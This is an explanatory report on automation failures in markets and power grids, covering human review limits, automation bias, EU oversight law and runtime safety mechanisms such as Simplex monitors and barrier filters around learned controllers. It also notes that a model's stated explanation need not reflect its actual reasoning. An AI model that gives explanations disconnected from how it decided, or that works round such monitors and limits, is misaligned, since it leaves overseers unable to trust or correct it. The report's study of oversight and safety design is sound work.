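Suppose the fund started with $100 of capital and $800 of positions. After the loss it has $76, while its positions still total about $800, because the shares it owns have fallen and the ones it owes have risen. It must close $192 of positions, almost a quarter of the total, to return to a ratio of eight to one. If all prices then return to their starting levels, the smaller portfolio recovers only about $18, and the fund ends with $94.

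Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo looked for signs of their trading in public data. They ranked about 1,500 US companies by five well-known formulas and tested how far the rankings explained which shares traded most heavily. The rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading in early August, but never more than 5% before July. Khandani and Lo date a first burst of selling to 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. High-speed hedge funds that normally bought from hurried sellers seem to have pulled back on 8 August, after two days of losses. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August.

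This is indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative and speculative. They first wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even the people directly involved may not have fully understood it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official description of the program, which aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute,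 "without regard to price or time".

Such a rule helps hide a large order, because the program sells most when the market is busiest. If others trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, it sells 900 in the next. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and at 80,000 contracts a minute the program would sell 7,200. But high volume doesn't always mean many buyers. Fast traders can buy and resell the same contracts repeatedly, which raises volume without adding anyone who wants to hold them.

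By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1%. Buy orders for a total of fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level that morning. According to an account by the exchange operator CME, published by the SEC, the price fell 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in the last half second. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied afterwards, and the E-mini rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

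The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

Researchers have argued about the cause ever since. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early results fed into the official report, had records that identified the account behind each trade. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price just before the price moved. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing.

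In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They examined all the orders at millisecond intervals and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fit the official account, but this kind of research can show little more than a good fit, because nobody outside the firms knows how the other programs active that day worked and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large sale.

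The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. CME Group (2010) credited the pause, which gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that published prices for a popular fund that tracks the same index had been increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which ones were old, though Aldrich and colleagues describe this idea as preliminary. The pause may still have been necessary, even if it was not enough alone.

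### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The company installed new code on the router in 2012, but one of the router's servers still had old code for a discontinued feature. According to Quimbee's legal case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, parent orders sent to this server on 1 August activated the old code, which produced millions of child orders.

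In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight Capital's router sent over 4 million orders to fill 212 small customer orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Its staff had a warning in time, unlike the FirstEnergy operators in 2003, who had received no alarms. Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but had not connected it to the router, so orders continued after the firm passed its own limits.

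Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that the orders disturbed the prices of more than 140 stocks. A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and the firm later merged with a competitor.

### Zillow's house purchases, 2021

Zillow used price forecasts to buy houses directly from their owners, planning to resell them soon afterwards. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Its house-trading business lost $422 million in total, according to Inman's *Zillow to shut down iBuying program Zillow Offers* (2021), and Zillow expected to lose at least another $240 million in the following quarter.

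House prices had soared during the pandemic, and a model trained on rising prices will overvalue houses when growth slows. Rich Barton, the chief executive, instead said the business was closing because house prices had proved far harder to predict than the company expected. This suggests that the company should have trusted its forecasts less from the beginning.

A company that buys homes can also lose money with a pricing model that is right on average. Suppose half its offers for houses worth $400,000 are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners know what their houses are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company overpays by $20,000 on every purchase. A test on all the houses would still show an average error of zero. Zillow's published results do not show how much of its loss came from this effect.

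The loss stayed within the company. Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and could wind the business down over several quarters, though it planned to lay off a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

### Classifying the four failures

| Case | What was wrong | Incorrect or stale | How the failure grew | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Estimates of risk | Stale | Common cause, then cascade | Mainly one type of fund |
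| Flash crash, 2010 | Rule that sold in proportion to volume | Incorrect | Cascade | Whole market, for under an hour |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | Stale code, incorrect installation | One fault repeated millions of times | One firm |
| Zillow, 2021 | Price forecasts | Probably both | Common cause across its own purchases | One firm |

The hedge funds' rankings of shares were not far wrong, since most of the affected prices soon recovered. The funds' estimates of risk were out of date because so many funds had adopted similar methods. An analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo concluded that the risk models had not accounted for quantitative funds becoming a group in which losses could spread from one fund to another. Testing each fund's model separately would have missed this, as it would in the earlier example of 20 controllers that share a model.

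The 2010 selling rule was incorrect because anyone selling $4.1 billion of futures should expect that other traders may be nervous. An AI model trained mostly on days when heavy trading coincided with plentiful buyers could make the same mistake, because it would learn to sell faster as volume rose.

Knight's failure came less from how the code was written than from a server running the wrong version. Replacing the new code with a neural network would not have prevented that, and it might have made the fault harder to find, since the right and wrong versions of a trained model can both produce orders that look reasonable.

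Speed and automatic reactions help explain why only the 2010 flash crash became systemic. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each fall in price caused more selling within moments. Zillow's bad purchases gave other homeowners no reason to sell, and houses take weeks or months to change hands. Knight's orders were as fast as those in the flash crash, but other firms went on trading, and the rescue kept Knight from defaulting on its debts.

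### What regulators can measure

In 2007 outsiders could not see how many funds held the same shares, and regulators now have a similar problem with AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that global technology companies are gaining control of more parts of the AI supply chain. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board found that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks. Market correlations were among the hardest to monitor, partly because data is scarce.

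The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out the view of the committee that monitors risks to Britain's whole financial system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists the committee's concerns about AI, including trading in financial markets, the core decisions of banks and insurers, and reliance on outside suppliers. Members of Parliament later criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank replied in April 2026 that it was running simulations and working with authorities abroad on how AI agents might affect trading. The simulations focus on herding, in which many traders buy or sell together.

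### Speed in a crisis

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. They use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their argument rests partly on strategic complementarity, which means that someone gains more from an action when others take it too.

An invented example shows how this works. Each of many funds holds an asset and must decide whether to sell.

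| Fund's choice | Value if others hold | Value if others sell |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $100 | $70 |
| Sell | $95 | $85 |

A fund does better to sell whenever it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other funds will sell. Suppose bad news raises that estimate from 20% to 30%. If people make the decision, some will hesitate for a day or two, and a central bank has time to lend money or calm the market. If every fund runs a similar program on the same data, the programs' estimates all pass 25% at about the same moment and the funds sell within seconds, so the sell-off that each program gave a 30% chance is certain to happen.

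After a smaller shock, such as news that raised the estimate only to 20%, none of the same programs would sell, though some nervous people might. In the later version of the paper, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) now expect AI either to increase systemic risk or to stabilise the system, depending on factors such as the severity of the shock and the AI's objectives. They still expect future crises to be more intense.

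The earlier version advises financial authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to firms' systems, because officials working at human speed may respond too late. All this is theory, and there has been no crisis dominated by AI traders to test it against.

### Experiments with language-model traders

In a typical herding experiment, each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time and the price is fixed. If the first two traders buy, a third whose hint favours selling should still buy, because two hints outweigh one. Every later trader is in the same position, so they all buy because of the first two hints, which economists call an information cascade. Both of those hints are wrong 9% of the time, and then everyone makes the same mistake.

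Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which language models took a test that researchers had given to financial professionals. The models followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A firm would probably give its agents a similar instruction, so this result may be closer to real trading.

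*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language-model traders show many of the patterns that psychologists and economists have found in human investors. However, they act more consistently on their expectations. A person who expects prices to fall may still put off selling, while an AI agent with the same expectation is more likely to sell. Delay can cost an investor money, but it also spreads selling over time, so a market without it might fall faster.

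The same experiments showed that changing the agents' instructions could make the simulated market more stable, and the paper proposes that regulators use such instructions as "cognitive guardrails". This would be cheaper than retraining a model. But if every firm had to use the same instructions, a mistake in them would affect every agent at once.

None of these experiments shows how often AI agents will cause a crash in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, calls flash crashes and matching trading signals only "mechanistically plausible". According to Nagaraj and Lee, no experiment has yet tested whether agents copy one another more when markets are under stress, which is when copying would do the most harm.

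### Could AI traders steady prices?

The experiments offer some evidence that AI traders could make markets calmer. Traders who rely on their own information bring new facts into the price and are less likely to continue a rise or fall merely because others started it. Better forecasts could also help AI traders recognise when a price has fallen too far.

Relying on one's own information only helps if traders have different information. The herding experiments gave each agent its own hint, but two trading firms may use the same language model to read the same news. They could then sell together without either copying the other. In 2007, similar formulas led most of the hedge funds to the same shares without any need to imitate one another. Buying models from different suppliers may not provide much variety, because leading language models made similar errors in the forecasting comparison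 described earlier.

The case for better-informed traders is stronger. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of a flash crash depends on the balance between fast traders who use up the available orders and slower ones who trade on what an asset is worth. AI could improve that balance by making it easier to estimate value and spot bargains during a panic. Khandani and Lo think such buyers may have helped end the losses of August 2007, when new money came in to exploit distorted prices.

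Such traders must also be willing to buy while prices are still falling and risk losing money before they are proved right. In 2007, the high-speed funds that usually bought from hurried sellers had no obligation to keep buying, and they appear to have cut back just as the selling grew worse. An AI trader instructed to limit its losses might do the same, even if it had valued the shares accurately.

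## What human review can and cannot do

Knight Capital's staff had about 45 minutes to stop their faulty order router, but nobody acted on the warnings. Spain's grid operators had less than a minute and a half between the first losses of generation and the blackout of April 2025, so even a quick response would have come too late. A person can prevent serious harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

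Suppose control software wrongly moves load onto a transformer, which will overheat in 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after one minute. The operator needs 12 minutes to find out why the load moved, two to choose a response and one to move it back, which leaves four minutes. If the transformer would overheat in 10 minutes, the operator would be too late even with an instant alarm, because the other steps take 15 minutes.

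Understanding what the system is doing can easily be the slowest step in human review. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information. Better displays have probably shortened this time since 1983, but it would have to shrink a great deal to fit into the 84 seconds of the Iberian collapse.

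How long a person has to review an action also depends on when the review happens. If the action needs approval, they have as long as it can safely wait. Once the software has acted, they can only interrupt it, and the time they have depends on how quickly the damage builds up. After that, they can only repair the damage.

| Case | Time until serious harm | Review before the action | Interruption | Repair |
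|---|---|---|---|---|
| California solar plants, 2016 | Fraction of a second | Too slow for each disconnection | Too slow | Engineers changed the settings |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 84 seconds | Too slow for each disconnection | Too slow once the collapse began | Power back by about 4 a.m. the next day |
| Amazon's address records, October 2025 | None | Impractical for constant updates | Too slow | Records back after 2 hours 37 minutes |
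| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Possible for the installation, not for each order | Possible, but nobody acted on the emails | Investors rescued the firm |
| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour | Too slow for relays | Possible in principle, but operators lacked information | More than a week until full power returned in parts of Ontario |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | No known deadline for the task | Possible, but not required | Unknown | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

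Amazon's repair in October took two and a half hours, but that does not mean anyone had time to prevent the outage. Kiro's task is the best candidate for human approval, since a repair to a cost-tracking tool could probably have waited for a second engineer.

People can also examine a rule long before it is triggered. Engineers had years to question the voltage settings on the California inverters, though nobody could have reviewed the disconnections as they happened.

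### The case for removing people

Speed is the strongest argument for automatic control. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

A person may be unable to check software's work even when it acts slowly enough to watch. A program that sets the output of 50 power stations every four seconds makes 45,000 adjustments an hour. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can apply more precise criteria to more variables than a person can, so an operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear when the operator should overrule it.

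Bainbridge also cites research going back to 1950 which found that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Asking them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms failed. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's alarms failed and nobody in its control room noticed.

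People can introduce errors too, like the analyst who left the state estimator's automatic runs switched off in 2003. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation into a driverless taxi run by Waymo. The taxi passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the taxi wrong information.

Waymo had told Senator Markey that its cars can reject such advice, but in this case the car's check failed to catch the person's error. One case cannot show how common such errors are, and all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether remote staff prevent more mistakes than they cause.

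### The case for keeping people

The best-measured benefit of human knowledge in the cases so far comes from the French demand forecasts of 2020. When researchers gave a self-adjusting model the date of the lockdown, its error in the first month fell by about a quarter. The model otherwise had only temperatures, the calendar and past demand. This is evidence for giving software human knowledge as an input, not for having a person approve each forecast. The lockdown was also a change that everyone knew about, and an operator would have no such advantage over the software if a sensor were miswired.

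People are also useful when software can no longer repair itself, as when engineers restored Amazon's address records by hand. During the FAA's nationwide ground stop, officials halted new departures to protect flights already in the air. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better than AI at interpreting context and weighing competing values, as when an operator must choose which district loses power. They expect AI in unfamiliar conditions to fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Their argument draws on other research, not a trial of their own, but some agents in recent benchmarks behaved similarly by continuing to follow old plans.

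The evidence on whether people recognise new conditions is mixed. Cloudflare's staff first mistook the effects of their faulty file for an attack, and Microsoft took three hours to establish that it was short of servers. In both cases, people knew that something was wrong long before they knew the cause. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information narrow people's attention in a crisis and make them less able to cope with complexity.

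Removing the operator does not remove human error, because designers also make mistakes. Bainbridge added that designers automate what they know how to and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so the operator has to fill the gaps.

These arguments mostly concern different tasks, and Sharma and Pursiainen divide the work accordingly:

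- Software alone stabilises equipment when people would be too slow.
- Software handles steady operation and predicts maintenance needs, while a person supervises and can take over.
- A person approves each step when operators restore service or reconfigure the system.
- People set the goals and limits in a crisis, when decisions may involve political or ethical choices.

Supervision is the weak point in this scheme because people are bad at watching a process that nearly always works. This matters little for maintenance, where a wrong prediction may take weeks to do damage, but someone supervising live control would need dependable alarms and enough time to respond to them.

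For situations that leave operators only a little time, Bainbridge suggested "buying time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. For example, control room staff might rehearse disconnecting one district so that they can do it within a minute and diagnose the fault afterwards. Such training needs a realistic simulator and frequent practice, and it works only for types of failure that somebody has foreseen.

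### Skill loss and automation bias

Automation can erode the skills operators need to take over from it. Bainbridge explained this by comparing how experienced and inexperienced operators change a plant's output. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

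Bainbridge also worried that future operators would lack the experience of the first people to supervise automated plants, who had once run them by hand. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Automatic control can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. Suppose a demand forecast gets slightly worse every month. Automatic generation control makes up the difference each time, so frequency stays normal and operators see nothing unusual until the reserve runs out.

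Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automatic system recommends. A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to detect. A reviewer sees 200 proposed switching actions a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 250 working days, 50 of the 50,000 proposals are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90% | 5 |
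| Complacent after months without trouble | 40% | 30 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 50 |

Even the reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so a company that checks only how often its reviewers are right would find almost no difference between the three. It needs to know what share of dangerous proposals they catch, which it could measure by adding some dangerous proposals as a test. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company might limit this effect by telling reviewers after each test that the proposal was not real.

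The effort of good review can also cancel out the benefit of automation. In a 1980 experiment that Bainbridge describes, a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and aircraft. There is more recent support for applying the argument to AI. Reed and colleagues support their warning about rubber-stamping with a 2024 experiment on the harms of over-reliance, and Amazon has described a case from early 2026 in which an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice before a retail outage. None of this measures how well grid operators review an AI controller's proposals, so the size of the effect in a control room remains uncertain.

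Language models may make the problem worse because they can justify any proposal in fluent prose. As Reed and colleagues point out, a model's explanation of its decision need not reflect how it reached that decision. A reviewer who reads a convincing reason for opening a switch may feel better informed than they are. Bainbridge proposed that the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. For neural networks, this could mean choosing a simpler model. CISA recommends interpretable models where possible and considers it an open question whether tools that explain complex models are good enough for industrial control.

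### When every car asks for help at once

A shared cause can overwhelm reviewers, just as it can make many controllers fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits at the junction until they answer.

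Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but the procedure had become outdated as the fleet grew. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo does not attribute the stoppages to errors in recognising the signals.

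In a filing to California's utility regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some signals failed as early as noon, but its cars handled them for hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

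The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo says 829 of its cars entered the affected area. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut and so stalled the cars. Waymo was also slow to answer its hotline for emergency crews because of the same surge.

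An invented example illustrates how quickly human review can break down. Suppose remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour from driverless cars and normally receive 200. If the cars ran into difficulty independently, the hourly number would usually stay within about 30 of the average, so there would appear to be plenty of staff. But if a power cut affects many cars at once and 4,000 requests arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 3,700 an hour.

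| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 310 | About 1 hour |
| 15 minutes | 925 | About 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 3,700 | More than 12 hours |

A real queue would level off sooner, because a waiting car sends no further requests. The backlog could not exceed the fleet's 800 cars. If it reached that limit, every car would be stopped and the longest wait would be 2 hours and 40 minutes.

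Doubling the staff would barely help, because they would still fall behind by 3,400 requests an hour. Keeping up would take more than 13 times the usual number. Recovery would also be slow. Once new requests fell back to 200 an hour, the original staff could clear only 100 old ones an hour, so a backlog of 800 would last eight hours unless the cars withdrew requests that no longer mattered.

Reducing the number of requests is more effective. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the example, the marker would have to prevent at least 92.5% of requests for the staff to keep up. It would also replace thousands of decisions about individual crossings with one decision about the region, so a mistake could affect every car there.

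Human approval of AI actions on a power grid could fail in the same way if a storm led hundreds of controllers to propose unusual actions within minutes. Actions that needed approval would stall, while those that proceed unless someone vetoes them would go ahead without review. Neither waiting nor proceeding is always safer. A stopped taxi may protect its passenger but block an ambulance, and a controller that waits for permission to disconnect an overloaded transformer may let it burn out.

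### Laws and official guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this category includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act allows such systems to operate fully automatically, without a person approving each action, provided their design lets people oversee them.

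Under the official text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness is a weak defence if attention fades even in motivated people. A stop button helps only if someone has time to press it and the system is safe when it stops. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes the need for a safe stop in its summary of Article 14.

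These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

The same law clarified which systems count as safety components. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that forecasts electricity demand could be classified either way. A supplier might describe it as a cost-cutting tool, but if its output sets the schedule for power stations without review, a bad forecast could contribute to a power cut in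 freezing weather.

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using a company's existing procedures for approving changes. They urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend bringing in a person when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold. Such a threshold has to leave that person enough time to understand the situation.

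As of August 2026, US state utility commissions had no guidance of their own on utilities' operational AI. Arizona's commission asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, according to Mondaq. These uses are largely advisory, so the answers may reveal little about AI that controls equipment.

Federal reliability standards apply whether or not a company uses AI. Mondaq notes that the standards' rules on managing changes may be hard to meet if a model updates frequently or runs with little human oversight. It is also unsettled whether regulators would treat a violation caused by an AI decision like one caused by a person. If an AI system causes a failure, the company that runs the power station could face a negligence claim for inadequate oversight. Mondaq therefore advises these companies to require human involvement in safety-critical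 decisions, which is practical only when the decision can wait for a person.

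## Technical limits on what an automatic system may do

When a decision cannot wait for a person, engineers have to build in protection beforehand. They can place a simpler mechanism between the software and the equipment, so that a wrong output cannot take full effect. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have, where relevant, built-in limits they cannot override. They also cite a 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on using non-AI safety functions to protect against failures in AI-controlled equipment. Such limits prevent some failures but can cause others.

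### The Simplex design

A safe envelope is the set of states or actions that a separate mechanism allows, regardless of the model's output. Engineers often enforce one with the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two runs the equipment. The high-performance controller, which is the learned one, normally runs the equipment, and the monitor switches to the simple controller as a fallback when the system nears a limit.

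*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can do much less than the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its fallback is a single preset manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up. On a grid, the fallback could be a rule that reduces the flow on a line at a fixed rate until the line is well below its limit. Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a neural network.

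The monitor must switch from the learned controller to the fallback early enough to keep the system within its limits. Suppose a line can carry 500 megawatts (MW) and the learned controller can raise the flow by at most 15 MW a second. The monitor checks once a second, and the fallback takes two seconds to take effect. The flow could rise by 45 MW in those three seconds, so the monitor must switch at 455 MW or earlier. If a slower communication link later increases the fallback's delay from two seconds to five, the flow could reach 545 MW, and the unchanged 455 MW threshold would no longer be safe.

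Simplex protects against any error in the learned controller that would push the equipment past a known limit. It can also switch to the fallback controller unnecessarily, and in the traditional design the fallback then stays in control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues propose retraining the neural network while the fallback is in control, then handing control back once it is safe.

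A fallback that is provably safe can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a system that does not need one. The system checks each proposed action together with a plan for staying safe afterwards, and if the check fails, it follows the last plan that passed. Safety then depends on the check, which needs a good model of the equipment and enough time to run.

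### The barrier condition

Switching controllers is abrupt. A control barrier function makes smaller corrections by limiting each action according to the safety margin that remains. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, defines safety as never leaving the set of safe states. In the step-by-step version in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter allows an action only if:

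h after the action ≥ (1 − s) × h now

Here s is a number between 0 and 1, so the margin may shrink by at most the fraction s in each step. If a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does not.

Suppose the line with a 500 MW limit carries 400 MW, s is 0.2, and a faulty controller tries to add 50 MW at every step.

| Step | Margin before | Increase allowed | Flow after |
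|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 20 MW | 420 MW |
| 2 | 80 MW | 16 MW | 436 MW |
| 3 | 64 MW | 12.8 MW | 448.8 MW |
| 4 | 51.2 MW | 10.2 MW | 459 MW |
| 10 | 13.4 MW | 2.7 MW | 489.3 MW |

The flow keeps getting closer to 500 MW but never reaches it. If s were 1, the filter would let the controller reach the limit in two steps. The filter would intervene early with s close to 0, but it would also block many useful actions.

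The calculation works only if the limit is correct. If hot weather has reduced what the line can safely carry to 450 MW and nobody has updated the filter, the flow passes the true limit at the fourth step. Restricting the controller also cannot undo a disturbance. If another line fails and adds 120 MW to the original 400 MW, the flow is already over the limit, and only equipment that can reduce it will help.

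Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) apply the idea to grid frequency in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. For example, if the lowest acceptable frequency is 59.5 hertz, the condition might let frequency fall by 0.1 hertz a second at 59.7 hertz but by only 0.05 at 59.6. When frequency would otherwise fall faster than the condition allows, inverters supply extra power.

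The ideal version of this filter needs information from the whole grid. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese therefore designed an approximation that each inverter can run from its own measurements, and calculated bounds on how far frequency might exceed its limits as a result. An inverter already at full output cannot supply more power. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) also warns that calculating how fast frequency is changing can amplify measurement noise. In 2016, false frequency readings disconnected solar plants in California.

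### Tests on simulated grids

A correct filter can still lack the means to keep a grid within its limits. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) put barrier filters around conventional generator controls on two standard simulated grids. In the most severe test, demand rose by 20% over two seconds. The simulation collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With it, the grid kept running, but some voltages left their permitted range.

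In a milder test, the filter cut the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it, because it could adjust the generators' settings only within a limited range. The mathematical guarantee applies only while at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. Some calculations also took longer than the 20 milliseconds between simulation steps, so on real equipment those results would arrive late.

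*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a safety layer around a learned controller. The layer simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks any that would overload a line. Malik removed a line from a small simulated grid and measured how long the rest kept running, up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions blocked |
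|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Same type of controller with safety layer | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with safety layer | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The safety layer tripled survival but left lines overloaded. According to the appendix, the layer replaces a blocked action with no action. This is one likely reason for the overloads, since doing nothing cannot relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded.

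On a larger grid, every version, including the learned controller alone, survived all 200 steps, so that test shows little benefit from the safety layer. The study is an unpolished preprint that still contains a note about replacing figures. Elsewhere, it describes a layer that searches for a corrective action instead of doing nothing.

Another approach builds limits into the controller's training. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks, includes a test in which researchers narrowed the permitted voltage range. Compared with no control, violations fell by 44% with a learned controller trained without safety constraints, by 32% with a simple voltage rule, and by only 9% with a controller trained with constraints. Under the original limits, all the methods had almost no violations.

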